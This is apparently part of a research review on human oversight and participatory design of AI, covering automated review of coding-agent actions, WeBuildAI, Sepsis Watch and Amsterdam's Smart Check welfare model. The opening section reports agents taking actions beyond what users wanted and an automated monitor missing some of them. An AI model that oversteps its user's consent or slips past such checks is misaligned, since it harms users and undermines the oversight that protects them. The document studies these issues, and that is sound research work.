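Developers have gone further and let the automated check make most of the decisions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that approves or denies Codex's requests to go beyond its sandbox. Anthropic made a similar check the default for many users in August 2026. In Anthropic's experiment, the check blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the check had allowed. Keeping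 human approval as well would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%, but the testers would still have had to read every prompt.

That comparison leaves out false alarms. In a separate Anthropic test of an earlier version, the check blocked 0.4% of actions in ordinary internal use. It missed about one in six of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented to it.

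The user is best placed to answer that question, so it seems sensible for the automated check to look for danger in thousands of routine actions, and for the person to make clear what they want and decide the doubtful cases. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its agent also goes back to asking for approval when the check has blocked it three times in a row or 20 times in a session.

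A tool that assists reviewers has to be selective to be useful. In its account of AI code review, OpenAI notes that an over-sensitive reviewer is acceptable during model training, but one that works with programmers has to earn their trust and avoid making claims about their intentions. A supervisor who keeps getting false warnings will probably start dismissing them, just as programmers approve prompts out of habit.

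Xu and colleagues also raise the concern that an AI reviewer may have the same blind spots as the system it checks. The benefits office could test for this by planting harmful actions and recording which ones the agent's reviewer misses. Caseworkers could then concentrate on those kinds of action. If the reviewer blocks the same kind of action every week, someone should find out why the agent keeps attempting it and have the agent changed.

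## How are workers and affected people brought into the design of AI systems?

Caseworkers who keep reversing the same kind of mark made by an AI tool could help redesign it. But projects vary widely in how much of the decision-making they share with participants, so the label "participatory" gives little information about who decided what.

### From being consulted to owning the outcome

Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, drew on nine traditions of research, from user-centred design to participatory democracy, to build a framework for comparing projects. It asks why people are taking part, what they can influence, who they are and what form their participation takes. The answers fall at four levels, which might look like this in the benefits office:

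| Level | What people do | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | Give opinions, which designers interpret | Applicants answer a survey about the form |
| Include | Discuss options that others have defined | Caseworkers debate which of the vendor's three screens to use |
| Collaborate | Help to create the options | Caseworkers and applicants draft rules for irregular income, and the office picks one |
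| Own | Set the procedure and decide the outcome | A committee of caseworkers and applicants decides which problem to tackle, how, and whether to buy a tool |

A project can reach different levels of participation on different questions. For instance, a committee might have the final say over the tool but consist entirely of people the vendor picked. Delgado and colleagues want organisers to specify how much influence they are offering, but don't argue that every project should aim for ownership. Some applicants may well prefer a short consultation to a year of committee meetings.

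### What there is to decide

A decision support tool involves at least seven decisions that an organisation could share:

| Decision | Question for the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Whether to build or buy | Would a reminder letter solve most of the problem? |
| What to predict | Does "suspect" mean probable fraud, or any fault in the file? |
| Which data to use | May the tool look at an applicant's old debts? |
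| How to trade off errors | How many honest applicants may the tool wrongly mark as suspect to catch one more faulty application? |
| What the interface shows | Does the caseworker see the reason for a mark? |
| How people can appeal | Can applicants reach a person before a payment stops? |
| When to stop | What error rate among seasonal workers would make the office suspend the tool? |

Caseworkers and applicants could discuss all of these without knowing how to train a model, as long as someone explained the likely consequences of each option.

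In practice, AI projects mostly involve participants in decisions about the interface. Delgado and colleagues analysed 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods. All 80 projects let participants shape the interface, for example by helping to design how the system explained its outputs. Only eight involved them in deciding the system's scope and purpose, and eight let them influence the model, such as the information it used or the threshold for classifying cases.

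None of the 80 projects let participants reject AI as a solution. This is partly a result of how the researchers found the projects, since a workshop where participants chose a reminder letter instead of AI would probably not have led to a paper on AI design. The search method is less likely to explain the other results. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 projects. In 57, people gave their views only once, and just three projects involved community members from beginning to end.

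Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers who had written these papers, many of whom had wanted to do more. The interviewees described company targets set from above, pressure to publish quickly and funding that could run out before they had built a relationship with participants. One admitted that "participatory" sometimes meant two hours of someone's time, but thought this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues argue that this is not always true, partly because token participation can crowd out more meaningful participation.

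Some projects saved time by using stand-ins for the people affected. Teachers played children, actors played patients, and technology companies asked employees to speak for customers of a similar background. If a benefits office let caseworkers speak for applicants, it would miss the people who gave up halfway through the form, because caseworkers never meet them. Those people may know most about what is wrong with the form.

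A newer review, *Participatory AI & Social Justice* (Lupetti, Harrington and colleagues, 2026), still describes participation as mostly short-term and consultative. *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks* (Magana Arango and Shilton) reviewed 95 projects from 2017 to 2024 and found examples of participation at stages from defining the problem to auditing the finished system. It selected projects for their variety, so it shows that more ambitious participation is possible but not how common it is.

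### WeBuildAI: a model of each person's preferences

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), one of the more ambitious projects, let people without programming experience decide what an algorithm should aim for. The researchers worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Shops and other donors call the charity when they have surplus food, a dispatcher chooses an organisation to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. Dispatchers often chose whichever organisation was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients, but someone had to decide how much further volunteers should drive to reach people in greater need.

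The researchers recruited 23 participants (counting one couple as one participant) from the charity's staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations. They used earlier interviews to select eight factors that people thought should matter, including travel time, the area's poverty rate and the number of weeks since an organisation's last donation.

Each participant then saw 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which of the two should get a donation. Software used these choices to estimate how much the person cared about each factor. It assumed that people give every recipient a score,

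score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈,

where each x is a fact about the recipient, such as its travel time, and each w is the weight that the person gives to that fact. The software looked for the weights that best matched the person's choices, while allowing for some inconsistency. For example, someone who kept choosing a poorer area over a closer one would end up with a large weight for poverty and a small one for travel time.

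Participants could also write their own scoring rules, and many then judged more pairs to update the model the software had learned from their earlier decisions. Fifteen people later compared their two models without knowing which was which. Ten chose the learned model, and five chose their own rules. One of the five preferred his rules even though they predicted 76% of his choices on new pairs and the learned model predicted 90%. He thought a policy should follow from principles, so he didn't trust his case-by-case answers.

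### Adding up the votes

When a donation comes in, each person's model ranks all the eligible recipients. The system combines the rankings with the *Borda rule*, a voting method in which the last option on a list gets no points, the next one up gets one point, and so on.

Suppose a carload of bread could go to a nearby pantry, a shelter in a poorer area or an after-school club in the poorest area, half an hour away. To keep the example small, a single model represents each group:

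| Whose model | Pantry | Shelter | Club | Votes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 2 | 1 | 0 | 46 |
| Recipient organisations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 24 |
| Volunteers | 2 | 1 | 0 | 19 |
| Donors | 0 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| **Total with equal votes** | 4 | 5 | 3 | |
| **Total with weighted votes** | 130 | 111 | 59 | |

If all four groups have an equal vote, the shelter wins. More groups rank the pantry first, but none ranks the shelter last. If each group's points are weighted by its number of votes, the pantry wins.

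The rankings are invented, but the votes in the last column are the ones WeBuildAI used. Participants said how much influence each group should have, and the researchers averaged their answers to set the votes. Nearly all participants gave the most influence to the staff because the staff knew the whole operation. That was reasonable, but it left the staff with almost half the votes, even though the algorithm was partly meant to correct their habits.

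The system shows a dispatcher its top 12 recommendations, along with how each group ranked them on average, and the dispatcher makes the decision. Participants liked having a human in charge who might know things the algorithm did not take into account, such as which organisation would turn a crate of peaches into pies.

### What the participants learned

People also learned about their own and each other's views by building the models. One volunteer realised that they had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size should not matter. Employees found that they disagreed about size. The volunteers' models varied widely, although employees had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives. An employee who saw this said that perhaps the charity heard mostly from the people who complained.

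After seeing the models, eight participants became more sympathetic to the charity, some because they had found the choices so difficult. But one volunteer trusted it less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty.

Lee and colleagues tested the finished algorithm on 1,760 past donations. It spread them more evenly than the dispatchers had, reducing the Gini index, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 100, from 68 to 42. The median distance fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. The results are encouraging, but they do not show that participation caused the improvement. The researchers compared the algorithm with dispatchers and with random choice, but not with an algorithm that engineers had designed alone. Dispatchers tended to pick organisations they remembered, so any software that considered every organisation might have spread the food more evenly.

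The people who ate the food did not take part, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally knew nothing about the delivery process and that the charity had no contact details for them. All but one of the participants were white, an imbalance the researchers hoped to correct in later work.

The method also limits what people can say. A volunteer who thinks the charity needs a refrigerated van cannot express that by choosing between two recipients. Robertson and colleagues found a similar problem when they interviewed parents and others about school admissions, where the format for stating preferences determines how people can participate. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?*, which also looks at school admissions, argues that individual preferences are a useful signal but that people also need more expressive ways to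 take part. People's views also change, so a model that votes for someone for years may vote for opinions they no longer hold.

### Workshops, community projects, panels and audits

In a co-design workshop, people can question the choices they are given. Caseworkers might act out a difficult case with a paper version of the screen, much as the graphic workers in UTOPIA did, and discover that the payslip they need is three clicks away. A dozen people can find such a problem and redesign the screen in an afternoon, but they cannot establish how often it occurs, and managers can ignore the new design. Involving a union may help. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Tom Kochan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described how Kaiser Permanente, an American healthcare provider, let its workers and their unions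 help design new facilities and the technology in them.

In community-led design, the people affected start the project themselves. Magana Arango and Shilton give the example of Masakhane, in which community members develop machine translation for African languages that have few digital resources. A group like this can decide what to build, which data to share and whether to continue. Its main limits are lack of money and lack of control over systems that other organizations run. Gloria Washington of Howard University told the National Academies workshop that a project to collect and protect recordings of African American English had initially lacked computing infrastructure and funds to pay participants. Lack of control would be the bigger problem for benefits applicants, because building their own tool to help people fill in the form would not give them control over the tool the office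 uses to judge the form.

A citizens' panel is better suited to questions about what a public body ought to do. Organisers choose members at random, and the members hear from experts and debate the options before making recommendations. They could discuss, for example, how the office should trade off the tool's two kinds of error. But if 3% of residents claim the benefit, a random panel of 40 will include about one claimant on average, so the office might need to reserve places for claimants. The office also doesn't have to follow the panel's advice, and political support may not last. When Magana Arango and Shilton repeated their searches a year later, information about participatory AI strategies in several countries had disappeared after changes of government.

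Users can also examine a system after it is built. WeAudit, a tool from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, helps ordinary users look for harmful behaviour in generative AI, alone or together, and report what they find. Magana Arango and Shilton describe a larger event at the Defcon security conference in 2023, where security experts and a varied group of invited participants tried to make language models produce errors. People with different backgrounds will try things that developers did not think of. However, these audits do not measure how often a system fails in normal use, because participants look for failures and report the ones they notice.

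Users' audits also come too late to influence the decision to build the system, and the organisation that runs it still decides whether to fix the problems users find. Wikipedia has dealt with these limits better than most. According to Magana Arango and Shilton, its volunteer communities worked with engineers to adapt automated moderation to their needs, then audited the software in use to check that it still matched their values.

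### The person who translates

After any of these exercises, somebody has to turn what people said into something a developer can build. Suppose applicants tell a workshop that the office treats them like cheats because their pay goes up and down. Experts could relabel old files so that the tool learns that irregular pay can be honest. Developers could make the tool require stronger evidence before it marks a seasonal worker as suspect, though this would also let through more faulty applications. They could also change the screen to show a year's income instead of a month's. Or the complaint might be about the tone of the office's letters, in which case changing the tool would not help.

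Each of these interpretations is fair, and whoever chooses between them has a great deal of power. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) calls such people "participation brokers" and reports interviews with 18 of them. These brokers decided who took part, at which stages, and how to use the results. Some said that participants labelling data became frustrated when the conversation narrowed to the formats a model needed, because they had come to talk about their problems.

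Brokers found it hardest to involve people in developing the model itself, and several thought involvement mattered less there than in collecting data or testing the results. They also worked much more with a system's users than with the people it was used on. One broker said of medical tools, "We're nowhere near having patients participate in algorithm development." The researchers selected projects known for collaboration, so other projects may well be less open. They also did not interview the participants, who might give a less favourable account.

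A broker can also keep engineers and participants apart. One engineer told Delgado and colleagues that user research specialists had talked to participants a lot, but that the engineer hardly got to. An engineer who never hears an applicant describe seasonal work is more likely to see irregular income as just another column in the data.

*From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* recommends that brokers teach participants about machine learning and act as their advocates. A broker paid by the vendor may find it hard to advocate for participants when the best response to a complaint is also the most expensive. A simpler safeguard would be to record what participants asked for, what the developers did about it and what they left out, then show participants the record while the design can still change.

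WeBuildAI reduced the need for a translator, because participants set the weights directly and could inspect the result. But the researchers still chose which factors people could weigh, and left out some that participants had mentioned, because there was no reliable data on them.

### When the model comes from a supplier

Many organisations will buy a tool built on a general-purpose model, such as a large company's language model. By the time the benefits office signs a contract, the supplier has already chosen the training data and much of the model's behaviour. Elmqvist and colleagues, citing Suresh and colleagues, call the resulting limit on what communities can control a "participatory ceiling". Lupetti and colleagues also see a deeper conflict between participation, which produces knowledge about a particular place and its people, and developers' desire for general-purpose models to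 work everywhere.

Some developers have asked the public for input at an earlier stage. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic told the National Academies workshop that the company had used an online tool called Polis to let people propose and discuss rules for how its models should behave. Its developers then used the responses to write rules for further training. Ganguli said the resulting model seemed less biased, but acknowledged that it would be valuable for outsiders to check this. The company decided how to use the public's suggestions, and the exercise was too general to address whether a model accounts for seasonal work. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) discusses an even larger group, the many people who contribute to AI systems simply by being online and have no direct relationship with them.

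Local participants can still help decide whether to buy the tool, which tasks to give it, what instructions and documents it receives, when it must pass a case to a person, how applicants can appeal and when the office should stop using it. If the supplier allows *fine-tuning*, which means training the model further on examples for a particular job, caseworkers and applicants can help select those examples. Elmqvist and colleagues warn that examples are an indirect way to give instructions, so the results can be hard to predict. Magana Arango and Shilton found little organised work on involving people in designing the instructions for language models, even though these are written in ordinary language and seem an obvious place to start.

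Suresh and colleagues propose adding a layer specific to a field, such as welfare, between the general model and its local uses. Benefits offices might, for example, join with unions and claimants' groups to maintain shared instructions and test cases. Together they would also have more bargaining power with a supplier than one office would alone.

Testing may give local people the most influence over a model they did not build. In some of the brokers' projects in the Global South, the data scientists came from elsewhere, but local experts tested the model and judged whether it improved on the existing system and was ready to use. Caseworkers and applicants could do something similar by assembling a set of difficult applications, agreeing on the right answers and deciding how many the tool must get right. They would need to repeat the test whenever the supplier updated the model, so the contract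 would have to give the office advance notice of updates and let it keep the old version, or stop using the tool, if the new one failed.

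## Does participation change systems, and does it help people to intervene?

A set of test applications that caseworkers and claimants have agreed on is useful only if a bad result changes the tool or stops the office from using it. The same is true of workshops and panels. Participation could help overseers by giving them an interface they can work with, or by changing the system they oversee. It could also lead an organisation to drop a system. There is some evidence on each of these effects, but most of it comes from single projects, which measured different things.

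### Graders who designed their own interface

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* is the most direct attempt to have overseers design their own tools. The researchers ran four workshops, each with three people who had experience of marking student work. Six participants were computer science students and six were psychologists, nearly all of them doctoral students. None had used AI for marking before.

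The participants started by checking a language model's marks for 41 answers to each of two test questions. They had 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most of them began by marking every answer again themselves and comparing the results. They later called this inefficient, and some said they had felt frustrated, bored or useless. All four groups later thought it would be better to check a selection, such as answers with full marks or none, where they expected the AI to do worse.

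In a second session, each group built its ideal interface out of paper. Participants wanted to know exactly what they were responsible for, how the AI reached its marks and where it was weak. They also wanted to do something worthwhile for the students and to have contact with colleagues. One group added a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers, and another added a penguin that danced when an answer was good.

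The most interesting ideas were to remove controls. Two groups left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each mark and kept only one for finishing the whole task, because deciding on every answer drew them back into marking. One of these groups also separated finding errors from correcting them. A designer who had never done the job could easily have built the screen around an "accept" button.

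The researchers then compared these requests with SMART, a model from organisational psychology. According to SMART, good work is stimulating, lets people master it, gives them autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. Drawing on both the requests and the model, the researchers decided on a list of 12 considerations for designers, such as how an interface can show overseers what difference their interventions made. The model helped to explain the participants' complaints. For example, re-checking easy answers is monotonous, and SMART links monotony to work that feels pointless. The model also added topics that the participants had hardly addressed, such as the freedom to choose when to intervene, which may matter more in jobs where time is short.

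Nobody built the interfaces or measured whether they helped people find wrong marks, and some of the participants' requests might make oversight worse. Several wanted the AI to behave like a colleague with whom they could discuss marks and share responsibility, but the researchers warn that a human-like AI could encourage overreliance. One participant preferred to look for marks that were too low, because "too many points do not hurt the student". An interface built around this preference would help graders catch marks that were too low but not those that were too high. That may be a sensible policy, but the university and its students should decide on it, and the workshops involved students only as graders.

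The participants also had only one short session of oversight and were not professional overseers. The study is therefore a good source of designs to test, but it cannot show that overseers who help design an interface catch more errors with it.

### A hospital warning tool and its nurses

Sepsis Watch, a tool that estimates which emergency patients are at risk of sepsis, has been in use at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina since late 2018. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. The hospital's own clinicians helped to develop the tool. Emergency doctors already receive many automatic alerts, so the hospital had nurses from its rapid response team monitor the tool. When a patient's risk is high, a nurse phones the doctor, who decides what to do.

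M. C. Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone", studied the tool with Elizabeth Anne Watkins. Their *Repairing Innovation* (2020) describes how much work the nurses did that no designer had specified. They had to judge when to interrupt a busy doctor and how to present a computer's warning to someone who ranked above them and knew the patient. Without this work, the warnings might have had little effect on treatment.

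The clinicians had real influence because they could shape the procedure around the tool as well as its screen. The nurses also changed how warnings reached doctors, an intervention that a count of overrides would not include. But such observations cannot show how often nurses or doctors caught a wrong warning. Even a fall in deaths from sepsis would be hard to attribute to participation, because it could equally come from the model's accuracy or from nurses watching these patients more closely.

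### Amsterdam asks its benefit claimants

Amsterdam's Smart Check was a real counterpart to the hypothetical benefits office. When someone in the city applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether the application looks suspicious enough to send to investigators, who can request bank records and sometimes visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), reported jointly by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first check. It hoped to investigate fewer people but catch more of the faulty applications.

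In autumn 2021, the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. Open Research Amsterdam, a website hosted by the city, describes a detailed presentation of the model's data and bias tests, followed by questions and time to deliberate. In March 2022, the council formally advised the city to stop.

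The council objected that treating age as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory. It also thought processing so much personal data was out of proportion to the problem, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. More broadly, it was concerned that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

The city removed age and some other variables that could lead to discrimination, then continued with the project. The council had changed what went into the model but had no power to decide whether the city should build one. Others the city consulted, including its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte, had approved the project.

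In the first tests, in 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The developers then changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases during training, and its gap between nationalities almost disappeared.

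When Amsterdam tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, the bias returned in the opposite direction. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found, using figures from the city, that the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

Accounts differ on whether the model otherwise worked well. Open Research Amsterdam reports that it seemed to do better than the old method and wrongly flag fewer people. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased and that the model was hardly any better than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved investigation. It suggests the threshold for flagging someone was too low. More than half of the past cases used for training had deserved an investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only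 about 7% of people. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold, but the new bias was harder to explain.

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city's executive, ended the pilot. The elected city council agreed with the decision in April 2024.

### Who decides what counts as fair?

The city had to choose a definition of fairness before it could test for bias, and the choice mattered a great deal. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version of the model:

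| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of those flagged who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the first measure, because they were about 30% more likely to face a needless investigation. It was unfair to Dutch applicants by the second, because a flag against one of them was more often wrong. Both are true because the model flagged 53% of the non-Dutch applicants and 35% of the Dutch ones. If one group submits more faulty applications, making a model fairer by one of these measures will usually make it less fair by another.

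The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That is a reasonable choice, and people who have been through an investigation could have helped to make it. They don't need training in statistics to discuss whether it is worse for a group to face more needless investigations or less reliable flags.

Claimants could also help decide which groups to check. Lighthouse Reports found that full-time parents were more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that the correction for nationality had widened this gap. The city had not looked at whether applicants had children. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, had helped found a group for women on welfare decades earlier, and someone with her experience might well have asked about single mothers. Participation could add this kind of knowledge to a bias test, but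 only if the people running the test ask for it before they choose the groups.

### Did the council stop Smart Check?

The Participation Council's advice may not have been what stopped the project. The project ended 20 months after that advice, and the reason Groot Wassink gave was that the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The evidence for this came from bias tests the city had planned itself. Hans de Zwart, an outside expert who had been advising the city, also called for an end to the project early that November.

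Criticism probably made a difference. Groot Wassink later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a model with enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. If nobody had objected, the city might have given the developers the extra year of testing they wanted. But the record is not enough to separate the influence of the Participation Council, de Zwart and ordinary politics.

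The council was right to worry about discrimination, although the bias in the pilot differed from the one it had pointed to in its advice. Its objection that the whole scheme was disproportionate did not depend on the results, because even an unbiased model would have processed every applicant's data to find a small number of faulty applications.

The staff who received the flags had several chances to intervene. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate it, and a third would decide on the benefit. The city also planned instructions and training to counter automation bias. These safeguards are better than having one person click "approve", but neither the register entry nor the analysis by Lighthouse Reports shows whether the council's involvement made staff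 better at rejecting wrong flags.

The pilot's figures might even leave out some failures of oversight. If the staff who judged whether flags were justified deferred to the model, they would have counted some wrong flags as justified.

The project cost the city an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Soon afterwards, the city abolished the Participation Council as well, on a proposal dated 12 December 2023 (cited in Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The timing alone doesn't show that the two decisions were connected. The rules for a later advisory council bar former members of the old one (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). This may bring in new voices, but it prevents the claimants who spent months learning to question a risk model from using that experience on the next one.

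### What a fair comparison would need

None of these projects, including the food-donation project WeBuildAI, compared a system designed with participation to one designed without it. The grading workshops had no comparison group, and neither Duke nor Amsterdam built a second tool without clinicians or claimants for comparison. The projects therefore cannot show that participation made a system more accurate or its overseers more effective.

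Amsterdam comes closest to showing a direct effect, because the city removed specific variables after the council objected to them. But nobody knows how the model would have behaved in the pilot with those variables left in. Removing age could have made it fairer to young applicants, less accurate overall, or both.

Systems designed with and without participation are hard to compare because each whole system counts as only one case. If one office designs its tool with claimants and another does not, any difference in results could come from the vendor, the staff or the local economy. Randomised trials would be easier for narrower questions, such as whether caseworkers catch more errors with a screen that other caseworkers helped to design.

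Participation can also change the project so much that the obvious measures no longer apply. If claimants persuaded the benefits office to send reminder letters instead of buying an AI tool, there would be no overrides to count and no model to test for accuracy. For a fair comparison, evaluators would have to look at what happened to applicants, such as how many got the right payment on time and how many were investigated needlessly.

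### What critics object to

Some researchers who favour participation also criticise how AI projects use it. Mona Sloane and colleagues (2020), in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make a project look more legitimate than it is. Abeba Birhane and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, also worry that organisations will co-opt participation, and think it is crucial to ask who should benefit most.

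The Amsterdam case gives this criticism some support. Open Research Amsterdam includes Smart Check in a list of examples of citizen participation and says the Participation Council provided "valuable input" on its design and use. The list doesn't mention that this input was a request to stop. However, the website's fuller account of the project clearly sets out the council's objections, so the omission looks more like careless summarising than an attempt to hide them.

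Timing is a more serious problem. When the city first presented the plan for Smart Check to the council, it had been working on it for about two years and had already decided to use a model to look for faulty applications. Van der Vliet and other advocates thought claimants had more pressing problems, such as the rising cost of living and having to document every change in their circumstances. The elected city council also learned of the project late, in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin, according to Elisabeth IJmker, one of its members. She said it was being informed rather than asked.

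Sloane and colleagues also argue that participation is work, and that organisations often benefit from it without recognising or paying for it. An applicant who spends six evenings helping the benefits office improve its tool is doing work that the office would pay a consultant to do. Amsterdam did pay members of its Participation Council something, since the decree that abolished the council let the city continue paying them for up to three months to finish their business. Payment makes it easier for people on low incomes to take part, but an organisation that pays its critics may be tempted to choose agreeable ones.

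Participants also may not represent everyone a system affects. Amsterdam had about 35,000 welfare recipients by the end of 2024, and 15 council members could hardly reflect all their views. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have approved the tool, because "there was too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. The 12 graders in the co-design workshops were an even narrower group, aged 20 to 32.

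How much this matters depends on what participants are doing. A single claimant can point out that a model uses age, and anyone can check whether that is true, regardless of how the claimant feels about the benefits system. But if the city wants to know what balance of errors claimants would accept, 15 people with strong views are a poor guide, and it would need to ask many more claimants.

### Must participants be able to say no?

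Many critics think participation means little unless refusal is an option. If the organisers will go ahead whatever people say, consultation can only improve or delay the project. In Amsterdam, the council refused by ending its engagement with the city after six months, and the city continued without it.

There is a good argument for letting elected politicians make the final decision instead of giving an advisory council a veto. The council's members did not stand for election, and other residents also have an interest in who receives public money. But this is a weak defence of what Amsterdam did, because its politicians heard about the pilot too late to have much say in whether it should start. The city could have sent them the Participation Council's advice in March 2022 and asked them to decide then.

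Another reply is that rejecting a tool leaves in place a process that may be no fairer. When Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, it returned to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". Asked about discrimination in the old system, van der Vliet said the council had always pointed it out.

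A refusal therefore does more good if participants can also say what should happen instead. IJmker and a colleague wondered whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact claimants in person. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. That tool would also use personal data and need its own safeguards, but a mistake would be less likely to get someone investigated.

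### Is participation owed even if it does not help?

The weakness of the evidence matters less to people who think participation is a right. IEAI (2025), a brief from an AI ethics research institute at the Technical University of Munich, calls participation "a fundamental right" for citizens as well as a benefit to them. On this view, claimants have a right to be heard about a tool that will be used to judge them, much as defendants have a right to speak in court even if judges rarely change their minds as a result.

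The argument matters most when participants ask for something that makes a system less accurate. Suppose age did help Smart Check predict faulty applications. The Participation Council would presumably still have wanted the city to remove age from the model, because it objected that judging people by age is discriminatory. A study that scored participation only by the model's accuracy would count that removal as a failure.

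But a right to take part does not settle how much influence people should have. The claimants in Amsterdam received a detailed explanation, asked questions and gave formal advice, which might satisfy a right to be heard but would not satisfy a right to decide. According to the brief, how best to involve citizens is an unsolved problem, and the process should be meaningful and have a real impact.

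The right also belongs to the people affected, so an organisation cannot use it as an excuse for poor oversight. An applicant the tool wrongly flagged still needs a caseworker who can spot and correct the mistake.

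## Who pays for research on oversight and participation now?

Public bodies would be the most likely funders of a trial testing whether caseworkers catch more errors with a screen that other caseworkers helped to design. They mostly support this kind of research through programmes on "responsible" or "trustworthy" AI. These programmes also fund work on music, drones and school lessons, so their totals are only an upper limit on what they spend on oversight and participation.

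### The United States

The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) is the clearest American example of public funding for research on participation. The National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology support it with $20 million. The University of Maryland's launch announcement, *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023), listed broader participation in AI design as part of the institute's approach.

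TRAILS is still making grants, and in August it announced a fourth round of seed funding, for five teams (George Washington University, *TRAILS Awards Over $515K for Trustworthy AI Research*, 2026). One team will have students help design a course on AI in public health. Another will study how local governments in Maryland and Washington, D.C., involve the public in decisions about using AI. That team includes Katie Shilton, who co-wrote the review of 95 participatory projects. The other three will study trust after AI failures, the language people use about trust, and safer drones. As TRAILS describes them, none of the five will test whether overseers catch a system's errors.

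NSF has closed a broader programme, ReDDDoT, which brought together teams from several sectors to work on the responsible design and use of technology. The call for proposals, *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT)* (2024), lists foundations including Ford and Patrick J. McGovern as supporters. NSF says the first round gave more than $18 million to 44 teams, or about $400,000 each. NSF's programme page now lists ReDDDoT as archived, though some of those teams may still be working.

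Researchers who study the people overseeing AI systems can still apply to NSF's general computing call, *Future Computing Research (Future CoRe)*, which covers human-centred computing as well as algorithms, networks and computer systems. NSF kept a section for human-centred computing when it reorganised its computing directorate, and the topics it lists for that section include how people and AI work as a team.

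The amount of money left is harder to determine. Granted AI's *NSF's Biggest AI Funding Door Closes September 10*, a post on a commercial site for grant applicants, reports that the directorate had made 474 grants this year, compared with an average of 838. That is a reason to ask NSF whether it has cut human-centred work, but it isn't evidence of such cuts, because the count covers all computing research and was published before the year ended.

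Private foundations could fill part of any gap. In October 2025, ten American foundations announced Humanity AI, a coalition that plans to spend $500 million over five years to give people more influence over AI. Its interests include democracy, education, culture, work and security, so only some of the money will go to participation in the design of particular systems.

### The United Kingdom

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder, pays for two large programmes. One is Responsible AI UK (RAI UK), led from the University of Southampton. UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances* described it as a four-year, £31 million programme, while King's College London's *Responsible AI UK* page says it lasts five years. RAI UK (2026) now puts UKRI's investment at £35 million, of which more than £17 million has gone into projects.

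The other programme, Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID), supports research from the arts and humanities. The University of Edinburgh leads it with the BBC and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI. UKRI's *Responsible AI projects to boost creative and environment sectors* gives its planned budget as £15.9 million up to 2028, and UKRI's *Bridging responsible AI divides (BRAID)* page now gives an end date of May 2029.

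Some of the grants closest to human oversight came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* lists 20 projects, chosen from more than 300 applications, on the safety of the institutions that use AI. One is about overseeing language models in clinics. Others look at how automation affects operators' skills, or develop training on AI risks for union workers. The grants lasted 12 months, a short time for studying whether operators lose a skill. *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a notice from the Cambridge data science centre C2D3, said AISI planned to offer larger awards in later rounds.

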